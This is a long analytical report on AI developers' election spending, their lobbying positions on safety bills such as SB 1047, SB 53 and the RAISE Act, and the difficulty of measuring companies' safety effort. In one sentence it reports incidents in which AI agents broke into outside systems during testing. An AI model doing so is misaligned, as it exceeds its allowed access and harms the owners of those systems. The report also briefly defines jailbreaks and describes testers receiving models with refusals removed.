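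OpenAI and Leading the Future both deny that the company ever funded the network, and OpenAI says Lehane has no current role in it. Leamer is well placed to know who pays for his work, but he may have been using "OpenAI" loosely to mean Brockman, much as journalists write "Andreessen Horowitz" for gifts from its two founders. Because Build American AI does not publish its donors, outsiders can't verify either account. Andreessen and Horowitz have given the network twice as much as the Brockmans, and their firm has opposed state AI laws that OpenAI came to support, so the network can't have followed the wishes of both pairs of donors on every bill. Lehane's role is good evidence that OpenAI's leadership helped shape the network at the start, but the evidence that OpenAI paid for it is much weaker.

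Brockman's conduct shows how hard it is to separate a company president's politics from the company's. Leading the Future had said that the couple would give $25 million in 2025 and another $25 million in 2026. Stan (2026), in *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation*, citing the New York Times, reports that in June Brockman told staff on Slack that he had "no plans to donate more at this time" and felt terrible that the group "keeps reflecting on the company". Lovely (2026), in *How employees forced OpenAI’s president to back down*, attributes the reversal to staff pressure.

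Accounts differ on when the withdrawal happened. Bloomberg places it after the New York primary of 23 June, in which Leading the Future had spent heavily. Stan dates the Slack message ten days after OpenAI's statement, which would make it about 11 June. If Stan is right, the primary result cannot have caused the reversal, although the campaign was already under way. The network had expected the money in the first quarter, so the Brockmans had held it back for months before the message.

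A workable rule is to record each gift under whoever legally owned the money, count only completed payments, and note whether the recipient focuses mainly on AI. The table applies this rule to the largest known gifts, in millions of dollars.

| Donor and recipient | Company | Executives | Investors | Mainly about AI? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic to Public First Action | 40 | | | Yes |
| Dario Amodei to Public First's network | | 1 | | Yes |
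| The Brockmans to Leading the Future | | 25 | | Yes |
| The Brockmans to a pro-Trump super PAC | | 25 | | No |
| Andreessen and Horowitz to Leading the Future | | | 50 | Yes |
| Elon Musk to all recipients | | Over 445 | | No |

Anthropic has spent $40 million of company money on elections, and OpenAI has spent none. With executives' gifts to AI groups included, the totals are $41 million for Anthropic and $25 million for OpenAI. OpenAI's side rises to $75 million if Andreessen and Horowitz are also counted, or to $50 million if the Brockmans' gift to the pro-Trump super PAC is added instead. Which company appears to spend more on politics therefore depends on which contributions are counted.

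The columns are also not equally reliable. An executive may give to serve the company or out of personal loyalty, which appears to explain much of Musk's giving. Musk has more control over xAI than Brockman has over OpenAI, which strengthens the case for linking Musk's giving to his company, but most of his money went to causes other than AI. Investors' gifts are the weakest guide to any one developer because venture capital firms have stakes in many companies. Miller and colleagues put Andreessen and Horowitz's total political giving at $116 million, less than half of which went to Leading the Future.

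### Donors and payments that stay hidden

Public First Action need not name most of its donors, so some of its money cannot be assigned to any column of the table. By 30 June the group had raised more than $80 million, including $20 million in the previous ten days, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). Anthropic had given only $20 million of that, so more than $60 million came from other donors. Anthropic's second gift brought the total to more than $100 million, of which the company supplied at most 40 per cent. Calling Public First "Anthropic's super PAC" therefore attributes a large amount of other donors' money to the company. Some of those donors may be Anthropic employees or investors, in which case the table understates the money on Anthropic's side.

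Leading the Future names more of its large donors, but it has obscured who ultimately received some of its payments. It routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, according to an Intercept analysis summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). When a super PAC pays a new corporation that then pays advertising firms, the super PAC's FEC reports name only the corporation. A watchdog group alleges that this breaks FEC disclosure rules. The practice does not hide donors, so it does not affect the table.

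Transformer reports that Build American AI and Leading the Future ran a $10 million campaign in 2025 for federal preemption of state AI laws. In June 2026, Build American AI admitted that one of its contractors had run anonymous accounts on X under false identities.

### How much the networks spent

Published totals differ because they cover different things. Tech Influence Watch, a tracker run by the writer Molly White, counted $79 million from AI super PACs across 68 House and Senate seats, according to Stan. Bloomberg reported at least $117 million for the two main networks, with at least $54 million for Leading the Future and more than $63 million for Public First. The $63 million figure comes from Public First itself.

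FEC records of direct spending on races show a smaller total and the opposite ranking. Sledge found that the two networks had spent $50.7 million on primaries. Leading the Future spent $27.4 million of that, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*, which leaves $23.3 million for Public First. By 26 October, Leading the Future had spent another $7.4 million on the general election and Public First another $1.1 million, bringing their totals to $34.8 million and $24.4 million.

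Spending in the last week can't plausibly account for Public First's remaining $38 million or so. Its own total probably includes transfers to other committees, such as $3 million to one supporting Scott Wiener in California, as well as spending on public education, state races and running costs. The FEC figures are better for comparing the two networks because they at least follow one definition.

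### The Bores primary

The most expensive contest for both networks was the Democratic primary in New York's 12th congressional district, which covers part of Manhattan. Leading the Future's first target was Alex Bores, a state assembly member who had co-written the RAISE Act, New York's law on advanced AI. He lost on 23 June to Micah Lasher, another assembly member. With 85 per cent of votes counted, Lasher had 39.1 per cent and Bores 35 per cent.

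Leading the Future spent about $8.2 million against Bores. Public First spent about $13.2 million supporting him, according to totals based on FEC filings, though Bloomberg and Stan both report $15 million. Added to Leading the Future's spending, the lower figure matches Sledge's finding, after rounding, that the networks spent $21.3 million on Bores in all. Public First may have passed the other $1.8 million to another committee or spent it through its non-profit, since neither would appear as direct spending by its super PACs. This is a guess, but it would mean both figures could be correct, with $13.2 million covering direct spending and $15 million covering everything the network spent.

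After his defeat, Bores said that "a handful of oligarchs" had spent over $10 million to make an example of the race (WYSU, 2026). That is nearly $2 million more than Leading the Future's filings show. His remark also omits the larger sum spent in his favour.

Outside spending favored Bores's main opponent, Lasher. A super PAC backed by Michael Bloomberg, the former mayor, spent $10 million supporting Lasher, according to HR NEWS. Together with Leading the Future's money, that makes about $18 million spent against Bores or for Lasher, compared with $13 million to $15 million for Bores. Lasher also had the support of the governor and the retiring congressman. We can't tell from a single result whether Bores would have won without Leading the Future's advertisements, and some observers thought the ads had helped him by letting him run as the industry's enemy.

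The result did little to change the district's position on AI. Lasher had co-sponsored the same state law and also campaigned on AI safety, yet he did not face similar attacks. Leading the Future's $8.2 million did not produce a representative who opposed such laws, so the spending makes more sense as a warning to politicians elsewhere.

### What the November results can and cannot show

Forty-one of the 48 congressional candidates Leading the Future backed won (85 per cent), compared with 10 of the 17 Public First backed (59 per cent). Bloomberg published these counts when two of Leading the Future's races were still undecided.

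The difference mostly reflects the races each network chose. Leading the Future gave to many candidates in safe seats, who would probably have won anyway. If 40 of its 48 candidates had a 97 per cent chance of winning without its help and the other eight had an even chance, about 43 would be expected to win even if its spending had no effect. The actual number was 41, slightly fewer. The real odds are unknown, but an 85 per cent success rate is compatible with no influence at all.

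The largest spending in close races went to candidates who lost. Leading the Future's American Mission and the linked Building the Future spent $4.8 million on Darline Graham, a Republican senator from South Carolina, who lost a state that Donald Trump had won by 18 points two years earlier. American Mission also spent more than $500,000 each on Laurie Buckhout in North Carolina and Aaron Flint in Montana, and both lost. Democrats did well across the country, so these defeats don't show that the spending hurt the candidates. In Florida's 25th district, the same national swing favoured Leading the Future's candidate, the Democrat Jared Moskowitz, over a Republican whom Public First had supported.

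Sledge found that only 5 per cent of the networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races by late October. The final share is still small, but it is higher, because the $4.8 million for Graham alone equals 6 per cent of Tech Influence Watch's $79 million. Campaign finance and industry observers told Sledge that the super PACs had realised how unpopular AI had become. Voters' hostility to data centres gives that explanation some support, and Public First spent almost nothing on the general election until the final weeks.

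There is also a more ordinary explanation for why the networks avoided competitive general elections. In a district that one party always wins, the primary decides who goes to Congress, and because fewer people vote in it, the same advertising budget reaches a larger share of them. Leading the Future reportedly thought its money did more in primaries, where it could make candidates better known and shape their approach to AI. Most of the $50.7 million went to primaries whose outcome was in doubt.

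A count of November winners does not reflect that earlier spending. Valerie Foushee, a North Carolina Democrat, narrowly won her primary in March with more than $1.6 million in support from Public First, and her victory in November is weak evidence of whether the money mattered. The count also omits Leading the Future's best-known success, because it covers only candidates the network supported, and the network spent its $8.2 million in New York opposing a candidate.

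Much of the advertising did not mention AI. The networks paid for messages on subjects such as health care and the cost of living, which they expected to move more votes. A candidate who wins with that help has no mandate from voters on AI policy. The donors may gain the gratitude of a lawmaker who knows where the money came from, but even that is uncertain. Leading the Future's network spent over $2 million supporting Byron Donalds for governor of Florida, and he then supported state AI rules that its funders opposed. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat and one of the network's main beneficiaries, called for federal guardrails.

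The effect of election spending is hardest to see on politicians whom nobody attacked. In a WIRED interview quoted in the Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*, Sacha Haworth, director of the Tech Oversight Project, argues that Leading the Future set out to "intimidate [lawmakers] into not sticking their necks out". If this worked, the evidence would be in bills that legislators quietly weakened or never introduced, rather than in election results, so a network could lose most of its races and still get what it wanted.

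Whether pro-AI spending deters politicians also depends on whether they fear voters more. Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to President Biden, told Bloomberg that members of Congress would be "much more frightened" of voters than of the spending. In the NBC exit poll, two-thirds of voters said AI would do more harm than good. By October, even OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was saying that AI money in politics was clearly not working, and Conway had said he would not give to Leading the Future again.

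Leading the Future still has an advantage in Congress, where blocking a bill is easier than passing one. Its spokesman, Jesse Hunt, pointed out after the election that AI regulation needs 60 votes in the Senate. But the network's own main goal, a national law that overrides the states' AI rules, would ordinarily need 60 votes too.

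## What the companies ask lawmakers for

In September 2026 OpenAI asked Congress for mandatory testing, independent assessment and incident reporting for the most powerful AI models. Two years earlier it had opposed a California bill with much the same requirements. Anthropic has backed most of the recent safety bills, though it first persuaded California legislators to soften one of them. Google and Meta have mostly opposed such bills, often through trade associations.

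Lobbying reports don't show which side a company took, so the evidence for the companies' positions comes from letters, consultation responses, public statements and a few documents that journalists obtained. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from AI, listed the main developers' positions with the sources for each. Its *AI Safety Index* (2026) extends the list to 3 June 2026.

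### The measures and who took which side

- The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, puts strict duties on "high-risk" uses of AI and separate duties on companies that supply general-purpose models.
- The EU code of practice is a voluntary text that developers can sign to show they meet the Act's duties for general-purpose models.
- California's SB 1047 would have made developers of models costing over $100 million to train assess the risks before release, undergo independent audits and report safety incidents, with fines for failure, according to CSET's *California's Approach to AI Governance*. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024.
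- California's SB 53, signed in 2025, makes developers with revenue above $500 million publish a safety framework and report critical incidents to the state. It aims at catastrophic risks, which MultiState (2025) summarises as injury to at least 50 people or $1 billion in damage.
- New York's RAISE Act makes large developers write a safety protocol. The version the legislature passed in 2025 also banned the release of any model that the company's own tests showed to pose an "unreasonable risk of critical harm", according to Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch*.
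- Illinois's SB 315, which the state legislature passed in 2026, sets safety rules for developers of the most advanced models.
- California's SB 813, which Newsom signed on 9 September 2026 with a companion bill, sets up a framework for independent third parties to evaluate and audit AI systems.
- Federal preemption would override state AI laws. The Trump administration has asked Congress to do this for state laws that it considers too burdensome, according to WSGR Data Advisor, a law firm's blog.

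In the table, C means the company itself spoke, T means only a trade association did, and E means only an executive did. A dash means no recorded position, which does not prove the company was neutral.

| Measure | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Against high-risk label for general-purpose models (C; white paper, 2022) | – | Against the same label (C; press and watchdog reports, 2022–23) | Against strict duties (C; open letter, 2023) | – |
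| EU code of practice | Signed (C) | Signed (C) | Signed (C) | Refused to sign (C) | Signed safety and security chapter only (C) |
| SB 1047 | Against (C; letter, August 2024) | "Support if amended", then qualified approval (C; letters, 2024) | "Oppose unless amended" (C; letter, 2024) | Against (C; letter, June 2024) | For (E; Elon Musk's post on X, 2024) |
| SB 53 | Asked California to defer to federal and global rules (C; letter, 2025) | For (C; statement, 2025) | Against (T; TechNet, press reports, 2025) | Mild praise after it passed (C; statement, 2025) | – |
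| RAISE Act | – | Critical in 2025 (E; policy chief Jack Clark); later for (press report, 2026) | Against (T; letter to governor, 2025) | Against (T; letters, 2025) | – |
| SB 315 | For (C; blog post, 2026) | For (C; public endorsement, 2026) | Against (T; written comments, 2026) | Against (T; written comments, 2026) | – |
| SB 813 | For (C; policy statement, 2026) | – | – | – | – |
| Federal preemption | For (C; White House consultation, 2025) | Against, unless Congress passes something stronger (C; announcement, 2026) | For (C; White House consultation, 2025) | For (C; White House consultation, 2025) | – |

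On the three most recent state bills for which Google has a recorded position, its opposition comes entirely from trade associations. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), to which both Google and Meta belong, asked New York's governor to veto the RAISE Act and later opposed the Illinois bill. Membership doesn't prove that Google agreed with either letter. Meta is more closely connected to the New York opposition because it co-founded Tech:NYC, which also opposed the RAISE Act.

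OpenAI and Google signed the EU code after lobbying against stricter drafts of the law behind it. Signing is weak evidence that a company supports the law, since it is a convenient way to comply once the law exists. Companies could refuse to sign, though, as Meta did.

### OpenAI's private requests to the EU

*OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (Perrigo, 2023) reconstructs OpenAI's early lobbying in Brussels from documents that TIME obtained under freedom of information rules.

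Three OpenAI employees first met European Commission officials in June 2022. According to the Commission's record of the meeting, the employees worried that the AI Act would treat general-purpose systems as high-risk by default, which would have brought duties on transparency, traceability and human oversight. A Commission source told Perrigo that the employees did not say what good regulation would look like.

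In September OpenAI sent officials a seven-page white paper with more specific requests:

- It argued that GPT-3, the model that preceded ChatGPT, was not high-risk "by itself", although some uses of it could be.
- It asked officials to drop an amendment that would have made a system high-risk if its text or images could pass for human work. OpenAI thought a duty to label such content was enough.
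- It wanted providers to be able to update a system quickly for safety reasons without first going through a long official assessment.
- It sought exemptions for some uses in education and employment, such as drafting exam questions or job descriptions.

OpenAI also described its own safeguards and called its approach "industry-leading". Daniel Leufer of Access Now, a digital rights group, read this as a request to let the company regulate itself. He pointed out that OpenAI boasted of its safety measures but resisted making them a legal minimum.

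In June 2023, the European Parliament approved a text that gave OpenAI much of what it wanted. The text dropped the amendment on human-looking content and did not treat general-purpose systems as inherently high-risk. Instead, providers of "foundation models" had a shorter list of duties, including risk assessments and disclosure of copyrighted training material. OpenAI told TIME that it supported this separate category and that policymakers had asked for its views in 2022.

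In May 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told Congress that a government agency should license the most powerful models. That same month he told reporters in London that OpenAI might "cease operating" in Europe if it could not comply with the AI Act, a warning he soon withdrew.

OpenAI's public and private positions did differ, but the dates make the contrast less stark. The white paper came eight months before Altman's testimony, and ChatGPT was released in between. OpenAI could also consistently want licences for the most powerful future systems while arguing that GPT-3 was not high-risk. Altman's complaints about the Act in May 2023 are better evidence of a gap, because he made them while he was asking governments to regulate.

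The documents can't show whether OpenAI's white paper changed the law, because Google and Microsoft had also asked for lighter duties on general-purpose systems.

### Anthropic's effect on SB 1047

Anthropic initially took a "support if amended" position on SB 1047. It mainly asked California to penalise developers after a catastrophe, rather than beforehand for inadequate precautions.

Legislators adopted several of its suggestions in August 2024. Under the amended bill, the attorney general could no longer seek penalties before harm had occurred, unless there was an imminent threat to public safety. The bill no longer created a regulatory agency, though it kept an oversight board. Developers would no longer face perjury charges over their safety statements, and they would have to take "reasonable care" rather than give "reasonable assurance" that a model was safe.

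Anthropic then wrote to Newsom that the bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs". It said it wasn't certain of this and still had concerns about some provisions.

One reading is that Anthropic improved the bill. Methods for testing advanced models were immature, so a law that let officials punish departures from approved practice could have locked in poor methods. Holding developers responsible for the harm they cause gives them a reason to find better methods. Changes that reduced the burden on companies might also have won the bill more support.

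The other reading is that Anthropic weakened the bill. In *Artificial Guarantees*, the campaign group ControlAI lists inconsistencies between what AI companies say and do. It contrasts Anthropic's warnings about extinction with the company's lobbying for fines only after a catastrophe. A fine can't undo a catastrophe, and by then the developer may be unable to pay. ControlAI also accuses Anthropic of lobbying against testing and auditing, but the bill that reached Newsom still required independent audits.

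The amendments clearly weakened enforcement. Whether they improved the bill overall is a matter of judgement, but they didn't win it enough support. OpenAI's opposition became public about a week after news of the amendments, Anthropic did not fully endorse the bill, and Newsom vetoed it. Still, Anthropic was the only one of the five developers to write in its own name that the bill was probably worth passing.

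### How positions have changed

After the veto, Newsom convened a group of experts to draw up a new approach, and SB 53 followed, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025). SB 53 is a lighter bill that centres on publishing frameworks and reporting incidents and doesn't require independent audits. Anthropic gave the 2024 bill qualified approval and fully endorsed SB 53 in 2025, which may reflect the differences between the bills more than a change in the company.

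Anthropic has also argued that a national standard would be better than separate state rules. The Future of Life Institute describes this as a departure from Anthropic's earlier support for state regulation, but a company can prefer a federal law and still oppose cancelling state laws before Congress has passed one. In 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in the New York Times that states should keep the power to set transparency and safety standards.

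OpenAI's requests have changed more. In 2025 it asked the White House for federal preemption. It also warned Newsom in a letter that "a patchwork of state rules" could slow innovation without improving safety, and urged California to align its rules with federal and global ones. Under such an alignment, a developer that had to follow only the EU code could have published less, because SB 53 required developers to publish certain safety documents in all cases, while the code required publication only where necessary.

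By June 2026 OpenAI had endorsed the Illinois bill, describing it as part of a "common baseline" among states. On 9 September its head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, called for mandatory national rules after several incidents in which AI agents broke into outside systems during testing. The company wanted this done before Congress adjourned in December and promised to keep supporting state legislation until Congress acted, according to *OpenAI pushes for mandatory safety rules after rogue agent incidents*, a Reuters report in The Standard.

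OpenAI's requests to Congress include evaluation before deployment, according to *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* (Stanciuc, 2026). The company's proposals overlap heavily with SB 1047.

| Feature | SB 1047, which OpenAI opposed in 2024 | OpenAI's proposal in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Assessment before release | Yes | Yes |
| Independent assessment | Yes | Yes |
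| Incident reporting | Yes | Yes |
| Cybersecurity requirements | Yes | Yes |
| How it selects models | Mainly training cost and computing power | What the model can do |
| Openly released models | Included if large enough | No restrictions |
| Level of government | State | National |
| Penalties | Fines, enforced by the attorney general | Not specified in press reports |

The matching provisions include some that OpenAI had specifically opposed. According to the Future of Life Institute, the company criticised SB 1047's third-party evaluations and incident reporting in 2024 as harmful to innovation and to American firms.

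OpenAI also endorsed four California bills on 9 September, so a preference for national over state law can't fully explain the change. It said it had not endorsed some of them before and had reconsidered because of a recent jump in AI capabilities. NDTV's *In Shift, OpenAI Calls For US Regulations On Most Powerful AI Models* reports that OpenAI had lobbied against some of the four. Newsom signed two of the four that day, including SB 813, so OpenAI's endorsement came too late to affect the legislature's votes on those two.

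OpenAI's new position also conflicts with that of Leading the Future, the super PAC network that the Brockmans helped fund. The Future of Life Institute reports that the network set out to fight "burdensome regulation", including safety testing before release.

Google and Meta have changed less, though Meta called SB 53 a step in the right direction with room for improvement after legislators passed it. By the following spring, the CCIA was opposing the Illinois bill.

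### Turning documents into data

To test whether policy positions change with political spending, a researcher has to code these documents, which means converting each one into numbers using fixed rules. For example, a document could be recorded as +1 if it supports a safety bill and -1 if it opposes it.

Software can help analyze thousands of texts. In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) studied public comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI. They coded the evidence commenters cited rather than their positions, but a study of positions could follow similar steps.

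The researchers gathered 13,698 comments and kept 2,664 after removing very short attachments, near-identical mass mailings and other unsuitable files. Four people checked that they could agree on what counted as a citation. The team then marked up 101 more documents by hand and used them to test a language model that extracted citations from the whole collection. About 82 per cent of the citation sentences the model extracted were correct, and it found about 90 per cent of the citation sentences in the hand-marked documents.

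The model was worse at identifying commenters' organisations, finding only 65 per cent of affiliations. That error would matter in a study of companies, but the researchers took affiliations from the government's records where they could.

For comments of equal length, businesses supplied less evidence than other groups, while universities, government bodies and civil society groups supplied more research and legal sources. Tran and colleagues therefore found little sign that public comments alone let industry dominate the information regulators receive. Earlier research cited in the paper, however, found that businesses have a disproportionate effect on final rules.

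In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Leach (2026) analysed six Senate hearings from 2023 and 2024, with 21 witnesses and 15 hours of testimony. Most witnesses represented the technology industry. Leach found that participants used stories about AI's past and future to support some kinds of regulation and make others seem unworkable or even anti-American. A simple count of positions would record a witness as a supporter of regulation even if they called for it in general while making every specific proposal sound impossible.

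For its index, the Future of Life Institute collects each company's statements, consultation responses, testimony and trade association positions, and seven outside experts then grade the companies from A to F. An A requires, among other things, public and legislative support for stronger safety standards, while messaging that undermines regulation counts towards an F.

These grades are for the category "Information Sharing and Public Messaging". Lobbying is one of its ten indicators, and each expert decides how much weight to give it. OpenAI and Google both received a B- in 2026, although only OpenAI had endorsed the Illinois bill. The listed positions are therefore more useful than the grades for studying lobbying.

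One of the seven experts, Sneha Revanur, may have a conflict of interest. She founded Encode, which was a sponsor of SB 53 according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The institute averages the experts' grades and keeps individual ones confidential, so readers can't check whether her role at Encode affected the results.

Coding rules can change the ranking even when the documents are the same. The next table scores companies on six measures: the EU AI Act, SB 1047, SB 53, the RAISE Act, SB 315 and federal preemption. A company gets +1 for favouring stronger rules, -1 for opposing them and 0 for no recorded stance. Opposing preemption counts as +1.

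| Company | Institute's record, including trade associations and executives | Only what the company itself said |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | +4 | +4 |
| xAI | +1 | 0 |
| OpenAI | -2 | -3 |
| Meta | -5 | -2 |
| Google | -6 | -3 |

Anthropic ranks first under both rules, but OpenAI and Meta change places, partly because of SB 53. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Policy Engagement on AI Safety Regulations* (2025) records "no public stance" on the bill for either company, while the second column counts OpenAI's letter to Newsom as opposition and Meta's mild praise as support. The second column also leaves out trade associations, which removes two of Meta's negative scores.

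xAI ranks above OpenAI in both columns mainly because it has said so little. With only five companies, choices like these could change the apparent link between spending and positions, so a researcher should fix the rules before looking at the spending data.

Dates need checking too. The institute places OpenAI's EU lobbying in 2023, the year TIME reported it, but the company sent its white paper in September 2022. Using the article's date in a study that matches positions to quarterly spending would put the white paper three quarters too late.

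### What coding misses

Researchers can only code positions that leave a public record. OpenAI's white paper stayed private for nine months, then became public because the European Commission has to answer requests for documents. Congress is exempt from the US Freedom of Information Act, so a similar paper sent to a senator might never become public. Companies that usually lobby in private will therefore tend to look more neutral than they are.

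Companies also sometimes apply pressure in ways other than publicly supporting or opposing a bill. During its legal fight with Musk, OpenAI subpoenaed Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at Encode who had worked on SB 53. The New Republic's *Risk Assessment* reports that OpenAI demanded "all documents concerning SB 53 or its potential impact on OpenAI". An index of companies' positions on SB 53 could still list OpenAI as having no public stance.

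Amendments also make companies' positions harder to compare, because a bill can keep its number while its content changes. Meta sent its letter against SB 1047 in June 2024, before Anthropic's changes, and OpenAI sent its letter in August, after them. The two companies opposed different versions of the bill, and coding both simply as "opposed" would hide that difference.

Supporters can also change their position. Tech Policy Press' *Inside the Lobbying Frenzy Over California's AI Companion Bills* reports that several advocacy groups withdrew their support for SB 243, a California bill on AI companion chatbots, in 2025 after legislators cut back its protections. A record of only their first statements would still count them as supporters. Recording the date and version of the bill with every position would avoid this.

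A harder case is a company that supports a weak bill to block a stronger one. Suppose a legislature is considering two bills. The first requires developers to publish a safety framework. The second also requires outside audits, incident reports and a power to stop the release of dangerous models. Northfold, the invented developer, publicly endorses the first bill and privately tells legislators that the first makes the second unnecessary. A coder would give Northfold +1, even if its lobbying kept the second bill's three additional protections from becoming law.

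Scoring each bill by its provisions and noting which rival bills were under discussion would show that Northfold chose the weaker one, but not why. The stronger bill might have had no chance of passing, or Northfold might sincerely have thought it unworkable.

OpenAI's call for a national law can be interpreted in the same two ways. A federal law with strict testing rules would add to developers' duties, while a weak one that cancelled state laws could leave them with fewer than they have now.

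## Measuring how much a company does for safety

AI developers publish a lot about their safety commitments but very little about their safety spending. In a 2026 survey, the Future of Life Institute asked nine AI companies how many of their technical staff worked mainly on safety research. Five answered the survey, but only Z.ai, a Chinese developer, gave a number, "10+".

Comparing safety effort with political spending therefore requires substitutes for a direct measure of effort, such as published research, the quality of safety frameworks and the number of promises kept. These are easier to collect, but each partly measures something other than effort.

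### Money and staff

The most natural figure to compare with the dollar total on a lobbying report would be the amount a company spends on safety. Company announcements are a poor substitute for that figure, as two sums in OpenAI's survey answers show. In March 2026 the OpenAI Foundation, the company's non-profit, promised to invest at least $1 billion within a year, with "AI resilience" as a main focus. AI resilience includes independent testing, industry standards and safety research, but the foundation also funds health work, and OpenAI did not say how it would divide the money. OpenAI also mentioned a $2 million budget for outside research on AI and mental health.

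The first sum is more than 300 times what OpenAI spent on federal lobbying in 2025, and the second is about two-thirds of that lobbying spending. Neither sum measures what the company spends on testing and securing its own models.

Staff numbers would be easier to compare, but the institute's survey contains no current safety headcount for any of the five main American developers. The institute asked companies to count each researcher and research engineer once, under their main team, and to separate immediate product safety, such as filters that block dangerous requests, from longer-term research. OpenAI named the leaders of its two main safety groups and listed eight subteams and projects. Anthropic linked to its teams' web pages, Meta named its teams, Google DeepMind left the question blank, and xAI did not answer the survey.

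Even if every company published a count of its safety staff, the counts might not be comparable, because companies use "safety" to describe different jobs. Z.ai's "10+" people work on product safety, including preventing jailbreaks, which are tricks that get a model to ignore its restrictions. Meta's answer included an AI security team.

Northfold, the invented developer, had 1,000 employees in its second year and counted 60 of them as safety staff. Of those 60, 25 did long-term research and 35 built filters and blocked jailbreaks. Northfold also had 40 security engineers, whom it did not count. Safety staff therefore made up 2.5 per cent of its workforce if only the researchers are counted, 6 per cent by the company's own definition and 10 per cent if the security engineers are included. A rival with the same staff could appear to put four times as much of its workforce into safety if it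 used the broadest definition and Northfold used the narrowest.

Scoring companies by labels has already produced one odd result. Wang and colleagues checked whether companies had kept their commitments to the White House, and gave a point for evidence that a company had empowered a "trust and safety" team. Only Google and Inflection, a smaller AI company, got the point, although OpenAI and Anthropic had both published far more evidence of safety work overall than Inflection had.

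Comparing a company with its own past avoids most of this problem, as long as the company keeps the same definitions. A reorganisation that moves 40 security engineers into the safety department would still look like a sudden increase in effort.

### Computing power and OpenAI's 20 per cent pledge

Computing power is one of an AI developer's scarcest resources, so the share that goes to safety research would be revealing. In 2023 OpenAI pledged 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured by then, over four years, to superintelligence alignment, which is research on making AI systems behave as intended even when they are far more capable than people. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) cites the pledge as a forerunner of more recent proposals to reserve computing power for safety.

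Outsiders could not audit OpenAI's pledge of a percentage of its computing power to alignment research. They would also need to know how much computing power the company had secured when it made the pledge, how much its safety researchers later used, and which projects counted as alignment research.

The wording also matters because the pledge covered only the computing power OpenAI had secured "to date", not what it might acquire later. Suppose Northfold has 100,000 chips and makes the same promise, which it interprets as reserving 20,000 chips for safety research for four years. If its stock doubles every year, it will end up with 1.6 million chips, and the 20,000 will be 1.25 per cent of them. Northfold will have kept its promise, but anyone who remembers it as "a fifth of our computing power" will misjudge the company's priorities.

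The four-year period also makes the pledge hard to check, because a company could use almost none of the promised computing power in the first three years and say it plans to catch up in the fourth. If the pledge allows this, outsiders could not have shown before 2027 that OpenAI had broken it, even with full access to the company's records.

Better monitoring would solve only part of the problem. Gan points to research showing that outsiders can detect and count computing power, and that cloud providers can tell whether a customer is training a model or running one. It is harder to tell safety research from research that makes models more capable, and some projects do both. A meter in Northfold's data centre could show that 20,000 chips were busy, but someone would still have to decide whether the work was safety research.

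More recent figures don't isolate safety either. According to Gan, one leading developer's 2026 accounts show that at least 73 per cent of its spending on computing power went to uses other than serving paying customers. That share includes training more capable models, so safety research could be a large part of it or almost none. In a 2026 filing that Gan quotes, Anthropic describes its computing power as "a single, fungible pool" that it directs among research, model development, customers and internal use, with no separate category for safety.

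Gan's paper uses an economic model which assumes that 5 per cent of all computing power goes to safety, but this is not an estimate of what any company does. The model gives another 50 per cent to research on capabilities and 45 per cent to customers, so safety receives about 9 per cent of the computing power used for research. The choice of denominator would matter as much with real data, especially when comparing a company with proposals such as that of Bengio and colleagues (2024), who want at least a third of AI research and development budgets to go to safety and ethical use.

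### Published research and outside testing

Anyone can count the safety research that AI companies publish. AI Lab Watch, a project by Zach Stein-Perlman, tracked this research and last updated its list in September 2025. The Future of Life Institute used that list for its own assessment and added newer work and research from companies Stein-Perlman had not covered.

A count of safety publications depends heavily on how companies choose to publish. In December 2025 OpenAI launched a blog for alignment research, partly to share work in progress. Its count could therefore have jumped that month even if its researchers were doing the same work as before. A company that keeps its findings secret would appear to do no safety research, however much it spent on it.

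A count also doesn't measure whether the research helps. Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, is one of the best-known kinds of safety research. One of the institute's reviewers argued that it is inadequate as a company's main technical strategy because "detection is not prevention". Someone who agreed would value a few working safeguards more than many interpretability papers.

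Outside testing before release is a closer measure of what companies actually do. OpenAI listed American and British government institutes and several independent organisations among the testers of its GPT-5.5 model. Anthropic named only the British institute in its survey answer and referred readers to its technical documents for the rest. Counting the names in the survey would make OpenAI look much more thorough, partly because it gave a fuller answer.

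The number of testers can also change for reasons unrelated to the developer. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, had early access to GPT-5.5 but chose not to test it directly, citing limited capacity and a longer-term assessment of OpenAI already under way.

The access a company gives testers is more informative than the number of testers. OpenAI gave some testers a version of its model without the training that makes it refuse harmful requests, and Google DeepMind gave testers its model with the relevant filters switched off. A tester who still faces refusals may underestimate what the model could do for someone who got around them.

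OpenAI listed only the two government institutes and METR as having no financial ties to the company. Google DeepMind pays its testers but says the payments do not depend on their conclusions. A developer's budget for outside tests would be a measure of its effort, but a large budget could also make the testers more dependent on the developer.

### Grading safety frameworks

Stelling and colleagues compared the safety frameworks of twelve companies with practices from industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. They scored every framework on 65 weighted criteria and published quotations and reasons for all 780 scores.

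Anthropic scored highest, at 34 per cent, and Cohere lowest, at 8 per cent. The median was 18 per cent. The scores are low by design, because the researchers held a young industry to the standards of much older ones, and they acknowledge that low scores may be natural at this stage. They calculated that a company matching the best existing score on every criterion would get 54 per cent.

| Part of the framework | Median score | Score with every peer's best practice |
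|---|---|---|
| Finding risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing risks and setting limits | 17% | 39% |
| Reducing risks | 21% | 54% |
| Internal oversight | 20% | 75% |

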